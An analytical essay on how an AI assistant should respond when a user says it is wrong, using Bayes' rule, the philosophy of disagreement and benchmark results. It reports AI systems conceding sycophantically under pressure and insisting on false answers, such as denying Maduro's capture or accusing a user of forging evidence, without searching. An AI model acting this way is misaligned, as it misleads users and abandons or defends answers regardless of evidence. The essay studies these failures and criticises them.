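# When disagreement with a user should prompt an assistant to gather evidence

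## Three responses to a user who says the assistant is wrong

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is built on a language model, a program that a company has trained on a very large body of text. Without outside help, the assistant can answer only from that training and the conversation. The training text stops at a date developers call the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives this date as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and adds that the models may lack later information. Newer models have later cutoffs (June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's developer documentation), but people always use a model after its cutoff, often for a year or more.

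Many assistants can use tools to get information from after their training cutoff. A tool is anything the assistant can call for information or action outside its own text, such as a web search, a database lookup or code that it runs. Google, for example, offers developers a search tool that connects its Gemini models to live web pages, so that the models can answer questions about recent events and cite sources. However, an assistant that has a tool may not use it, and this matters for much of what follows.

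An objection, in this section, is a user's statement that the assistant's answer is wrong, with or without a reason or another answer. The user may well be right, because the world may have changed since the training cutoff, the user may be looking at the thing in question, or the assistant may have made a mistake. But users also misremember and read outdated pages, and some object only to see how the assistant reacts. If the user says only "that's wrong", the assistant can't tell from the objection which of these cases it is.

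### Hold, concede or check

The assistant can hold (keep and defend its original answer), concede (adopt the user's answer), or check (use a tool or ask the user a question to get new evidence before deciding).

If the assistant holds to its answer when the user is right, it repeats a false answer, usually with more argument behind it, and the user may begin to doubt something true. If it concedes when the user is wrong, it abandons a correct answer because someone disliked it. A habit of conceding like this is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on an episode at OpenAI in 2025, describes it as excessive alignment with the user's point of view even where that view is false or harmful. An assistant that concedes to everybody is sycophantic even when the user happens to be right, because its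 agreement doesn't depend on the evidence.

One cause of the habit is that developers train assistants partly by adjusting the model towards replies that score well. People tend to reward agreement, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that in the 2025 episode, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI already had written rules against sycophancy, but they did not prevent it.

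Models from many companies give in to repeated disagreement. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London presented a report on chatbots and climate information, which Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises. In one experiment, the researchers obtained correct factual answers from fifteen models and then repeatedly disagreed with them. Every model eventually adopted an incorrect statement, though Bot Mutiny points out that this does not mean every model abandoned every answer. The challenger was always wrong, so an assistant that never changed its answer would have earned a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that models concede too much under repeated pressure, but not whether they would concede more readily to a user who was right. We would want to know that before recommending that models be more stubborn.

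Checking has risks too, though they are less obvious. It takes time and computing power, and its result can mislead. Web search is generally a good source for recent facts. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a test of six commercial chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026, with 150 multiple-choice questions a day drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services. The best three systems answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly. But *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article on the same study, notes that systems have more trouble reaching a correct answer when the question contains a wrong detail, such as a mistaken name, or when they retrieve a document that lacks the needed fact. Wrong details are a particular concern when a user objects, because an assistant that builds its search query from a mistaken user's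 words carries the mistake into the search.

### Why a second look is not a check

An assistant can also respond to an objection by reconsidering, which means rereading its answer, going through the reasoning again and reporting what it now thinks. Reconsidering adds no evidence, though it is easy to mistake for checking.

When the correct answer follows from material the assistant already has, as in a sum or a logical puzzle, reconsidering more carefully may find the slip. But even then it can fail badly. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answers three, and Husk correctly objects that there are four. The assistant then spells the word out letter by letter, which provides all the evidence it needs, but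 it answers three again and does much the same through several more objections.

A second look helps even less when the fact lies outside the assistant's training text, for example because the text is out of date. If the second look gives the same answer, the assistant has learned very little, because the same gap in the text would produce the same answer again. If it gives a different answer, the only new input is the user's displeasure, which is also little evidence about the fact. A check, such as a search, is more informative because its result depends on the fact, and it would probably have returned something else if the other party had been right.

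In a sequel to Husk's video, an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model when needed but had not done so in this conversation. Passing the question on would have been a check by the definition above, since the assistant would have gone outside its own text for an answer. Husk asked why pushback from a user would not prompt it to delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

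### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy had early access, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account of a disagreement with it about the date. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy gave it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, but it accused him of faking them with generative AI and cited small details in the thumbnails of an image search as evidence. Then he noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched, conceded at once and apologised.

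Karpathy told the story as a joke, and it is a single anecdote about what he thought was an earlier version running with out-of-date standing instructions. It is still instructive, because he supplied a good deal of evidence and it made no difference. A model that treats the user's claim as a trick can treat whatever the user pastes in the same way. The search results did not come through him, which seems to be why they settled a question that the same kind of material from him had not.

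People always use a model after its training data end, so a user who says that the date is later than those data suggest is very probably right. With search off, the model could not have looked anything up, but it needed no tool to work that out. It had some reason to be wary of forged articles, since it could not check them, but that does not excuse much. Before deciding whether to check, an assistant has to estimate how likely the user is to be right, given that the user has objected, and here the model's implicit estimate was far too low.

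Searching does not always fix the problem either, because the assistant may explain away what it finds. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also relays another user's report that Gemini, in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, doubted that it was November 2025 and even doubted the results of its own web searches.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela, and President Trump announced that American forces had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the main answers. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened and that Maduro was still in power,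 and attributed the idea to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the premise in similar terms. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's system did not make the mistake.

Wired asked a question that assumed an event had happened, and the assistant denied that it had. There was no earlier answer for Wired to object to, but the assistant was in much the same position as if a user had objected. The user's claim conflicted with what the assistant had learned in training, and it had to decide whether to trust its training, trust the user or look for evidence.

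Wired called the false answers expected behaviour for systems whose knowledge stops at a cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the Tow Center argues that the cutoff cannot have been the real obstacle. It attributes the false answers to ChatGPT's decision not to search, which it considers a product defect because OpenAI advertises live search.

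Another possible explanation is that OpenAI fixed the problem by hand. Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Wired and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". If so, the correct answer on 5 January may reflect that patch and be weaker evidence of how the system ordinarily behaves. This explanation is largely compatible with the Tow Center's view that ChatGPT had failed to search. OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model on the news within hours, so the patch more plausibly made a search more likely. Marcus himself observes that accurate reports were already online when Wired asked, so a search would have found them. On either account, ChatGPT had the wrong information because its training was out of date, and it gave that information to the user because it didn't search.

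The Tow Center does not suggest that an assistant should search every time. Live search uses computing resources and makes the user wait, so companies rely on automatic routing, software that uses a question's wording and context to determine whether to call a tool. They do not disclose how the routing works. It can also fail in odd ways. A spokesperson for Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so put less effort into answering it. An assistant therefore needs some rule for when to search, and a sensible one would weigh the computing and delay a check requires against its possible benefit.

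Three months later a user did correct ChatGPT about Maduro. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reprints the exchange. The writer had mentioned the capture in passing. ChatGPT answered that Maduro remained in power, and argued that so large an event would have filled every front page and set off emergency sessions at the United Nations. It asked for a source. The writer gave a list that included CNN, NPR, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress, and ChatGPT replied that the list did not correspond to reality, suggesting that the pages were spoofed or the search results faulty. Its reasoning had some basis, since extraordinary events do leave traces, but ChatGPT was inferring what the news coverage should look like when a search would have shown it the actual coverage.

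Conceding without checking did not serve users any better. The same post reprints a piece by the blogger Abe Gurko, who told ChatGPT that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. After a long quarrel, ChatGPT admitted that Gurko was right. But when Gurko showed it an edited draft of an article about the quarrel, it again said that Mamdani was not the mayor. ChatGPT had conceded without establishing the fact, so it had no evidence to keep it from reverting to its earlier answer.

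### A function and its argument

A smaller case from programming has the same parts and is easier to analyze. A user is writing a program with an assistant's help, and the program relies on a library, a package of ready-made code that other people maintain. The assistant says that one of the library's functions accepts a certain argument, a named setting that changes what the function does. The user replies that the maintainers removed that argument.

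The user and the assistant could both have good grounds for their claims. Maintainers sometimes remove function arguments between versions, and an assistant trained mostly on text about an older version will keep recommending them. The user, however, may have confused two functions with similar names, or read the release notes for a version they don't have installed.

If the assistant keeps its answer and the user is right, the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. If the assistant concedes and the user is wrong, the user rewrites code that worked and loses a setting they wanted. If the assistant reconsidered, it would only recall the same documentation. But it can run commands on the user's machine, so it can inspect the installed version of the library and see which arguments the function takes. This takes a little time, and it could mislead, since the machine may have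 more than one copy of the library and the program may use a copy the assistant didn't inspect. Whether to inspect depends on how likely the user is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

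## Estimating the chance that the user is right

The user in the library example has said only that the maintainers removed the argument. The assistant can't tell from that whether the user is right, but it can estimate how often a user in that position would be. This estimate, *q*, is the probability that the user is right, given that the user has objected.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Assume for now that exactly one party is right, so either the function still accepts the argument or the maintainers have removed it, and that the assistant is right about nine in ten claims of this kind. Its prior, the probability it should assign before the user speaks, is then 0.9 for its own answer and 0.1 for the user's.

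An objection can come about in two ways. Either the argument is gone and the user has noticed, or the argument is still there and the user has made a mistake. Multiplying each prior by the chance of an objection in that case gives the probability of each route. Dividing the one by the other gives the odds that the user is right, which is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, in its odds form:

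*q* / (1 − *q*) = [P(user right) / P(assistant right)] × [P(objection | user right) / P(objection | assistant right)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the objection is if the user is right than if the assistant is right.

Suppose that a user raises this objection with probability 0.4 if the argument is gone, since many users won't notice until the program fails, and with probability 0.05 if it is still there. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 9, so *q* is 8/17, or about 0.47. In a thousand conversations, for example, the argument is gone in 100, and 40 of those users object. It is still there in the other 900, and 45 of those users object by mistake. So 40 of the 85 users who object are right.

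If the user instead objects by habit and would dispute a correct answer with probability 0.3, the mistaken objections rise from 45 to 270 and *q* falls to 0.13. A user who is reading the installed code might dispute a correct answer with a probability of only 0.005, which makes *q* 0.90. All three users may type the same sentence to the same assistant and differ only in their rate of false alarms. Yet the assistant is very probably right when the habitual objector disagrees, and very probably wrong when the user reading the code does.

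Both the assistant and the user can be wrong. Suppose the user says that the maintainers renamed the argument, and gives the new name. The maintainers may have renamed it, but to something other than what the user remembers. Let the priors be 0.9 that the assistant is right, 0.06 that the user is right and 0.04 that neither is, and let the chances that the user would object in each case be 0.05, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.045, 0.024 and 0.008, and dividing these by their sum gives 58% for the assistant, 31% for the user and 10% for neither. The assistant now has a 42% chance of having been wrong, but if it adopts the user's name for the argument, it will be wrong more than two times in three. Losing confidence in its own answer is therefore a poor reason for the assistant to accept the user's. Both can also be right if they have different versions of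 the library in mind, in which case the assistant needs to find out which version the user has.

### What should move the likelihood ratio

Access to the facts matters most in the example, because it makes mistaken objections rare. A user who is looking at the code, the parcel or the patient seldom reports something that isn't there. The assistant usually has to infer from what users say whether they have this access, and many don't think to mention it.

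A user is also more likely to be right if they give a testable reason. A user who misremembers would rarely say, "The maintainers removed it in version 3, and the call now fails with this error." But the detail has to bear on the disputed point. A user who has confused two functions with similar names can accurately quote release notes for the wrong one.

The user's errors should also be independent of the assistant's. Suppose the user relies on a second AI assistant trained on much the same outdated documentation. When the argument is gone, the second assistant will usually miss this too, so the chance of a correct objection might drop from 0.4 to 0.1. If the chance of a mistaken objection stays at 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 2 and *q* is only 0.18. The user's agreement would be even weaker evidence, since the two assistants would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

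Repetition adds little, because someone who mistakenly believes they are right will repeat a claim almost as readily as someone who is right. If a user who has objected once does so again with probability 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, the second objection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and moves *q* from 0.47 to 0.50. An assistant that gave each repeated objection a ratio of 8, as it did the first, would raise *q* to 0.88 after the second and 0.98 after the third, with almost no new evidence. Forcefulness also adds little, because people who are sure are perhaps only somewhat more likely to be right than people who hesitate, and writing in capital letters is mostly a sign of annoyance.

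Who holds a view, and how many hold it, can sway a model. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale of answers. They then planted a position the model had not favoured, attributing the same position to the model's own earlier answer, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer it in 91% of trials when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when attributed to the user and 17% when attributed to another AI. Newer models showed much smaller gaps. In another experiment, three more copies of a model argued with it. The two least capable models lost confidence by roughly equal steps as more copies opposed them, even though copies of one model are hardly independent witnesses. Wang and Koch conclude that closeness to one's own view, ownership and headcount are not evidence. That is hard to dispute, but moral dilemmas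 have no agreed answers, and the results may not carry over to facts. When Wang and Koch used 17 factual items to repeat their test of how a proposed view's distance from the model's own affects the model, three of the four models no longer showed a significant effect.

### Kinds of claim

The prior and the likelihood ratio both depend on what the dispute is about. The invented figures below illustrate how much *q* can vary between users who are equally honest and polite.

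| The dispute concerns | Prior that the assistant is right | Chance of objection if the user is right | Chance of objection if the assistant is right | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own circumstances | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| An event after the training cutoff | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| A calculation | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| A stable public fact | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

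Users know what city they live in and what their screen shows, while the assistant is only guessing. The assistant should normally accept a user's correction about such facts, unless the user has something to gain by misreporting them.

An assistant should start out less confident that it is right about recent events the older its training text is. ChatGPT was far too confident about Maduro, as was Gemini 3 about the year. The user doesn't need special access to know better, because anyone who has seen this week's news knows something that the training text can't contain.

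A stable public fact, such as the capital of Australia, is the opposite case. The training text repeats it many thousands of times, and many people misremember it. The assistant should mostly stand by its answer, though the chance that the user is right has still risen from 0.01 to 0.20.

Calculations differ from all of these because the assistant already has everything it needs to check the answer. The user's objection is mainly a reason to redo the calculation, preferably by running code, and the new result largely replaces *q*, whatever its earlier value.

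In matters of taste, there may be nothing for *q* to measure. A user who finds a poem dull isn't mistaken about finding it dull, and an assistant that rewrites the poem isn't being sycophantic. But a user may mix taste with fact. A user who likes a cover letter may still be wrong about whether it contains a spelling mistake.

### An overconfident prior

The rule depends on a sensible prior and does not correct a bad one. Suppose that the assistant is right about nine such claims in ten but assigns itself a 0.99 probability of being right. With a likelihood ratio of 8, its *q* is 0.07 instead of 0.47. With the same prior, *q* is 0.45 for the user who is reading the installed code and is right nine times in ten. If the assistant assigns itself 0.999, *q* is only 0.07 even for that user, because each extra nine in the prior cancels a roughly tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio.

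An assistant can underestimate the chance that the user is right by using the same prior twice. Gemini 3's prior strongly favored 2024, so it treated Karpathy's articles as forgeries and then gave them no weight as evidence against 2024. The first step is partly reasonable, because an article dated 2025 would have to be fake if the year were 2024. But Bayes' rule already accounts for the prior when it multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds. If the assistant first lowers its estimate of the user's reliability because the user disagrees with it, and then applies its prior, it counts its own opinion twice, and no evidence that comes through the user can change its estimate much.

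Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the principle that, when responding to disagreement, one has to assess the other party's credentials independently of one's own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. For an assistant, this means estimating the user's reliability from the kind of claim, what the user can see and the reasons the user gives. The user's disagreement should not affect that estimate.

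### Disagreement between equals

The principle is part of a long dispute in philosophy over what to do when an epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone who has equally good evidence and is equally good at judging it. The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). Two friends split a restaurant bill using mental arithmetic, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Both are usually right, and neither is better at it. Christensen holds that each should become much less confident in their answer, because rational people allow for their own mistakes in handling evidence.

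Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the equal weight view, which holds that one should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. He argues that denying this view leads to an absurdity. Suppose you and a friend who is your peer at arithmetic often reach different totals, and each time you are entitled to think your friend is more likely to have made the mistake. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you were better at arithmetic without ever checking the correct totals. Elga also extends the view to advisers who are better or worse than oneself. An assistant needs this extension because it is seldom the user's peer, since it usually knows more about public facts and less about the user's life.

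Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the simplest case. Take a yes-or-no question on which the assistant is right with probability *a* and the user, independently, with probability *u*. If they disagree, the odds that the user is right are

*u*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *u*)]

When *a* and *u* are equal this is 1, so *q* is 0.5, however accurate the assistant and the user are. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 80%, *q* is 0.31. This simple case doesn't justify treating equal weight as averaging the two parties' probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that the most obvious readings of the view are untenable from a Bayesian standpoint.

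Thomas Kelly has argued against the view that people who disagree should split the difference. He originally held that if two people have the same evidence and one has judged it correctly, that person may keep their conclusion, because the other's misreading doesn't change what the evidence supports. He later accepted that a peer's opinion counts for something, but still holds that the original evidence counts too. On this view, splitting the difference can't make an opinion reasonable if both people have badly misjudged the evidence.

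I think the two sides differ less on the design of assistants than they seem to. Kelly's permission to stand firm applies to whoever has in fact reasoned well, but an assistant that has reasoned badly will usually believe it qualifies. A developer has to choose one way of responding for millions of conversations, so they can't use that rule and have to go by how often assistants and users turn out to be right. But Kelly has a point when the evidence itself is in the conversation. If the assistant has just displayed the library's code, and the code plainly lists the argument, the user's bare "that's wrong" adds very little to what both can read.

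Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that the advice to give ground becomes incoherent when the disagreement is about how to handle disagreement. He recommends giving ground on many matters but not on that one. An assistant could face this problem with a user who insists that it ought to accept whatever users say. It can accept what the user says about the library without accepting the user's view of how much weight users' claims should have.

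### Whether a doubt needs a change of belief

Two spectators who saw different horses win a race can suspend judgment until someone produces a photograph. But an assistant whose *q* is 0.13 still thinks it is right, and probably is. Is it still reasonable for the assistant to check?

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, holds that anyone who really inquires into a question is suspending judgment on it. Someone who rechecks whether the stove is off has reopened a settled question, and while they are looking they no longer simply believe that it is off. This can be proper without new evidence, because the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing or suspending judgment. But once they have seen the dial, felt the cold burner and heard a neighbour's report, the evidence is too good to justify suspending judgment. On Friedman's account there is then something wrong with checking again,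 even if another look would strengthen the evidence a little.

Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can check something while still believing it, or even knowing it. "I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking" is an ordinary thing to say. Inquiry does require openness to being wrong, but people can have that about things they believe. A further check can make someone more certain, make them less likely to lose the belief later, or guard against a different kind of mistake. In one of Woodard's examples, biologists who have seen certain structures in blood platelets with a light microscope look again with an electron microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

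Woodard's position seems stronger to me, at least for a reasoner that can work with probabilities. An assistant can give its own answer a probability of 0.87 and still find a few seconds of checking worthwhile, without first pretending to be undecided. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on *q* and on how much harm a mistake would do. Friedman's limit is still useful when a user keeps objecting. Once the assistant has inspected the right copy of the library, a fifth "that's wrong" gives it no reason to reopen the question.

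Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, makes the stronger claim that some doubts oblige a person to check. She imagines a diner, Andrea, who works out that dinner costs $45 and then hears from a trustworthy source that she has taken a pill that probably impairs her arithmetic. Andrea now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether she has handled her evidence properly, rather than new evidence about the prices. Palmira argues that Andrea ought to double-check. She could do so directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager, or indirectly, by testing whether the pill has worked or looking into whether her informant is reliable. An assistant can likewise check directly, by inspecting the library, or indirectly, by asking the user which version they were reading about.

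Palmira holds that the duty applies only when the evidence is strong enough, so an objection from someone who disputes everything would hardly trigger it. Practical concerns can also outweigh the duty, as when Andrea is already late to collect a friend from the airport.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

So far the user has had no reason to mislead the assistant. Suppose instead that a shop's assistant tells a customer the deadline for a refund has passed, and the customer replies that the parcel arrived ten days later than the assistant thinks. The customer is the person most likely to know when it arrived, but would also gain from claiming a later date even if it were false.

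The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled such claims, now called cheap talk, in 1982. In the standard example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a receiver who doesn't know it has to choose an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it.

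When *b* is zero, the sender can report the exact number and the receiver can believe it. Otherwise the receiver can't take exact reports at face value, because the sender would then add *b* to every one. Vague reports can still be credible. When *b* is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has nothing to gain from the wrong message. Senders on either side of 0.3 strictly prefer to tell the truth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message is informative, and the receiver does best to ignore them all.

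The customer's objection is weak evidence because many customers would make it even if their parcel had come on time. Perhaps 90% of customers whose parcel really came late would say so, and 60% of the others would say it too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and with a prior of 0.9 that the shop's records are right, the chance *q* that the customer is right is 0.14. Suppose customers know that the assistant can look up the courier's tracking data and that a false claim will probably be discovered. If only 10% of the others now make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 9 and *q* is 0.50, even before the assistant looks anything up. This improvement depends on customers expecting that the assistant might check. If it never does, they will find out, and their claims will become as weak as before.

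A programmer who wants working code, by contrast, has almost the same interest as the assistant, so *b* is close to zero. That is why "they removed that" could have a likelihood ratio of 8, even though it takes no effort to say and comes without support. The ratio would be much lower if the user objected only to see whether the assistant would give in.

### How models' updates compare with Bayes' rule

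*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measures whether language models revise their probabilities by about the right amount. In one task, seven openly available models saw a run of coin flips and predicted the next flip after each one. Their predictions generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, and the larger ones often became far more confident than the flips justified. In a separate task, models judged who was at fault in a social conflict. They leaned more towards the user when talking with that person than when reading the same account as bystanders.

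The first of these results is about a coin, so it doesn't show how much weight models give to a user's opinion. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that. They gave models questions without a certain answer, such as whether an argument between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack, whether an action was moral, or whether people in some country would find a behaviour acceptable. For each question, they asked a model for the probability of the outcome, its probability given a piece of evidence, and the probability of that evidence with and without the outcome. From the first and the last two of these, Bayes' rule gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome once it has the evidence. They could compare this with the model's actual answer without knowing the true outcome.

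They then asked for the probability in three ways: giving only the evidence, adding that a named third person believed in the outcome because of it, and adding instead that the user did ("I believe…"). The third person serves as a control, because some movement towards anybody's opinion may be reasonable. The extra movement when the opinion is the user's is therefore the better sign of sycophancy.

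Atwell and colleagues measured movement as a change in log odds. If they used natural logarithms, exponentiating their figures gives likelihood ratios, which show how strongly the model was, in effect, treating the user's opinion as evidence.

| Model | Total change in log odds when the user states an opinion | Equivalent likelihood ratio | Change from third person to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
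| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

At a ratio of 3.2, the words "I believe" would move a model from 50% to 76%, and at a ratio of 1.2 they would move it to 54%. Every model moved further for the user than for the third person. All of those differences were statistically significant, but they were very small for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Wording also mattered in a small test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where "I think" produced a total shift of 0.48 and "I'm pretty sure" produced one of 1.11.

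The comparison between the user and a third person is the cleanest part of the design because only the name of the believer changes. The totals are harder to interpret because the evidence appeared as a known fact in the neutral prompt, but only as somebody's reason for a belief in the other two. The totals therefore mix the effect of an opinion with the effect of presenting the evidence differently.

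The models were also inconsistent before anyone offered an opinion. With the neutral wording, their answers typically missed the Bayesian figure by 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the user's opinion increased the 1-billion-parameter Llama's error from 0.31 to 0.37 but reduced Mistral's from 0.45 to 0.42. Atwell and colleagues explain such improvements as accidents, in which a model that had adjusted too little for the evidence moves in the right direction for a bad reason. They also report that error rises when a model that has already moved too far moves further towards the user, but that follows from arithmetic, so only the size of the increase is informative.

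Training on answers that obey Bayes' rule partly helped. One version cut the small Llama's extra movement for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but its total movement fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The model had become much more responsive to third parties, so it had learned more to treat users like other people than to discount opinions. With five samples of each answer instead of one, total movement rose after this training, from 0.51 to 0.77.

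The study has some larger limits for estimating *q*. Its users gave an opinion before the model answered and never objected to an answer. The opinion always favoured the outcome, and in two of the three tasks the researchers had generated evidence meant to favour it too. Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since a model with an absurd prior can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong about almost everything. And the Bayesian figure gives the user's opinion no weight of its own, which is reasonable when the user has seen only the same transcript as the model, but not when the user has the library open on their screen. If Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that user's objection the same ratio of 1.2, it would estimate *q* at about 0.11, when the right figure is 0.90.

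## How well assistants judge corrections without checking

An assistant that doesn't look anything up has to judge a user's objection by what it already knows. The value of checking depends partly on how well it does this, since an assistant that could reliably tell correct objections from mistaken ones would seldom need to search.

Early experiments mostly counted how often a model gave way, which is a poor measure of its judgement. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions and found what it called sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. The model moved to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 15%. This split doesn't show that the models judged well, because it depends on how often they were wrong to begin with. A model that gave way at random would produce the same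 split if three quarters of its first answers were wrong.

### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Measuring how well an assistant judges corrections requires knowing both how often it concedes when the user is right (*H*) and how often it concedes when the user is wrong (*F*). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, converts these rates into *d′*, which measures how well the assistant tells right corrections from wrong ones, and *c*, which measures how readily it concedes.

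The theory assumes that each objection gives the assistant some degree of conviction that the user is right, and that the assistant concedes when this conviction passes a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case, following one bell curve when the user is right and another when the user is wrong. The first curve should be centred higher, and *d′* is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The measure *c* is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative when the assistant concedes easily and positive when it is reluctant to concede.

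*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area to its left. It is about 1 for 84%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 16%.

Suppose an assistant concedes to 84% of users who are right and 16% of those who are wrong. Its *d′* is 1 − (−1), or 2, and its *c* is 0. A pliable assistant that concedes to 98% of users who are right and 50% of those who are wrong also has a *d′* of about 2, but its *c* is about −1. A stubborn assistant that concedes to 16% of both groups has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of 1.

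If the user is always wrong, as in the UNESCO experiment, the test measures only *F*. The stubborn assistant would score as well as the first one, and the pliable assistant would score far below both, even though the pliable assistant, unlike the stubborn one, can tell right users from wrong ones. A developer can change *c* by making a model firmer or more accommodating. Raising *d′* requires giving the model more information or getting it to make better use of what it has.

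### Matched objections to seven models

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both rates for seven models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. They gave each model about 1,860 questions on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. They kept only questions to which the model gave the same answer four times, and used up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed, pressing for a particular wrong answer if the model was right and for the correct answer if it was wrong. The wording was the same in both cases and included no argument, so the model could judge the proposed answer only by thinking about the question again.

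Some users simply disagreed, while others claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook. The table gives the results for simple disagreement and textbook citations.

| Model | Concedes to a wrong user who disagrees | Concedes to a right user who disagrees | *d′* | *c* | Concedes to a wrong user who cites a book | Concedes to a right user who cites a book | *d′* with citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
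| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | unreliable | unreliable | 96% | 98% | unreliable |

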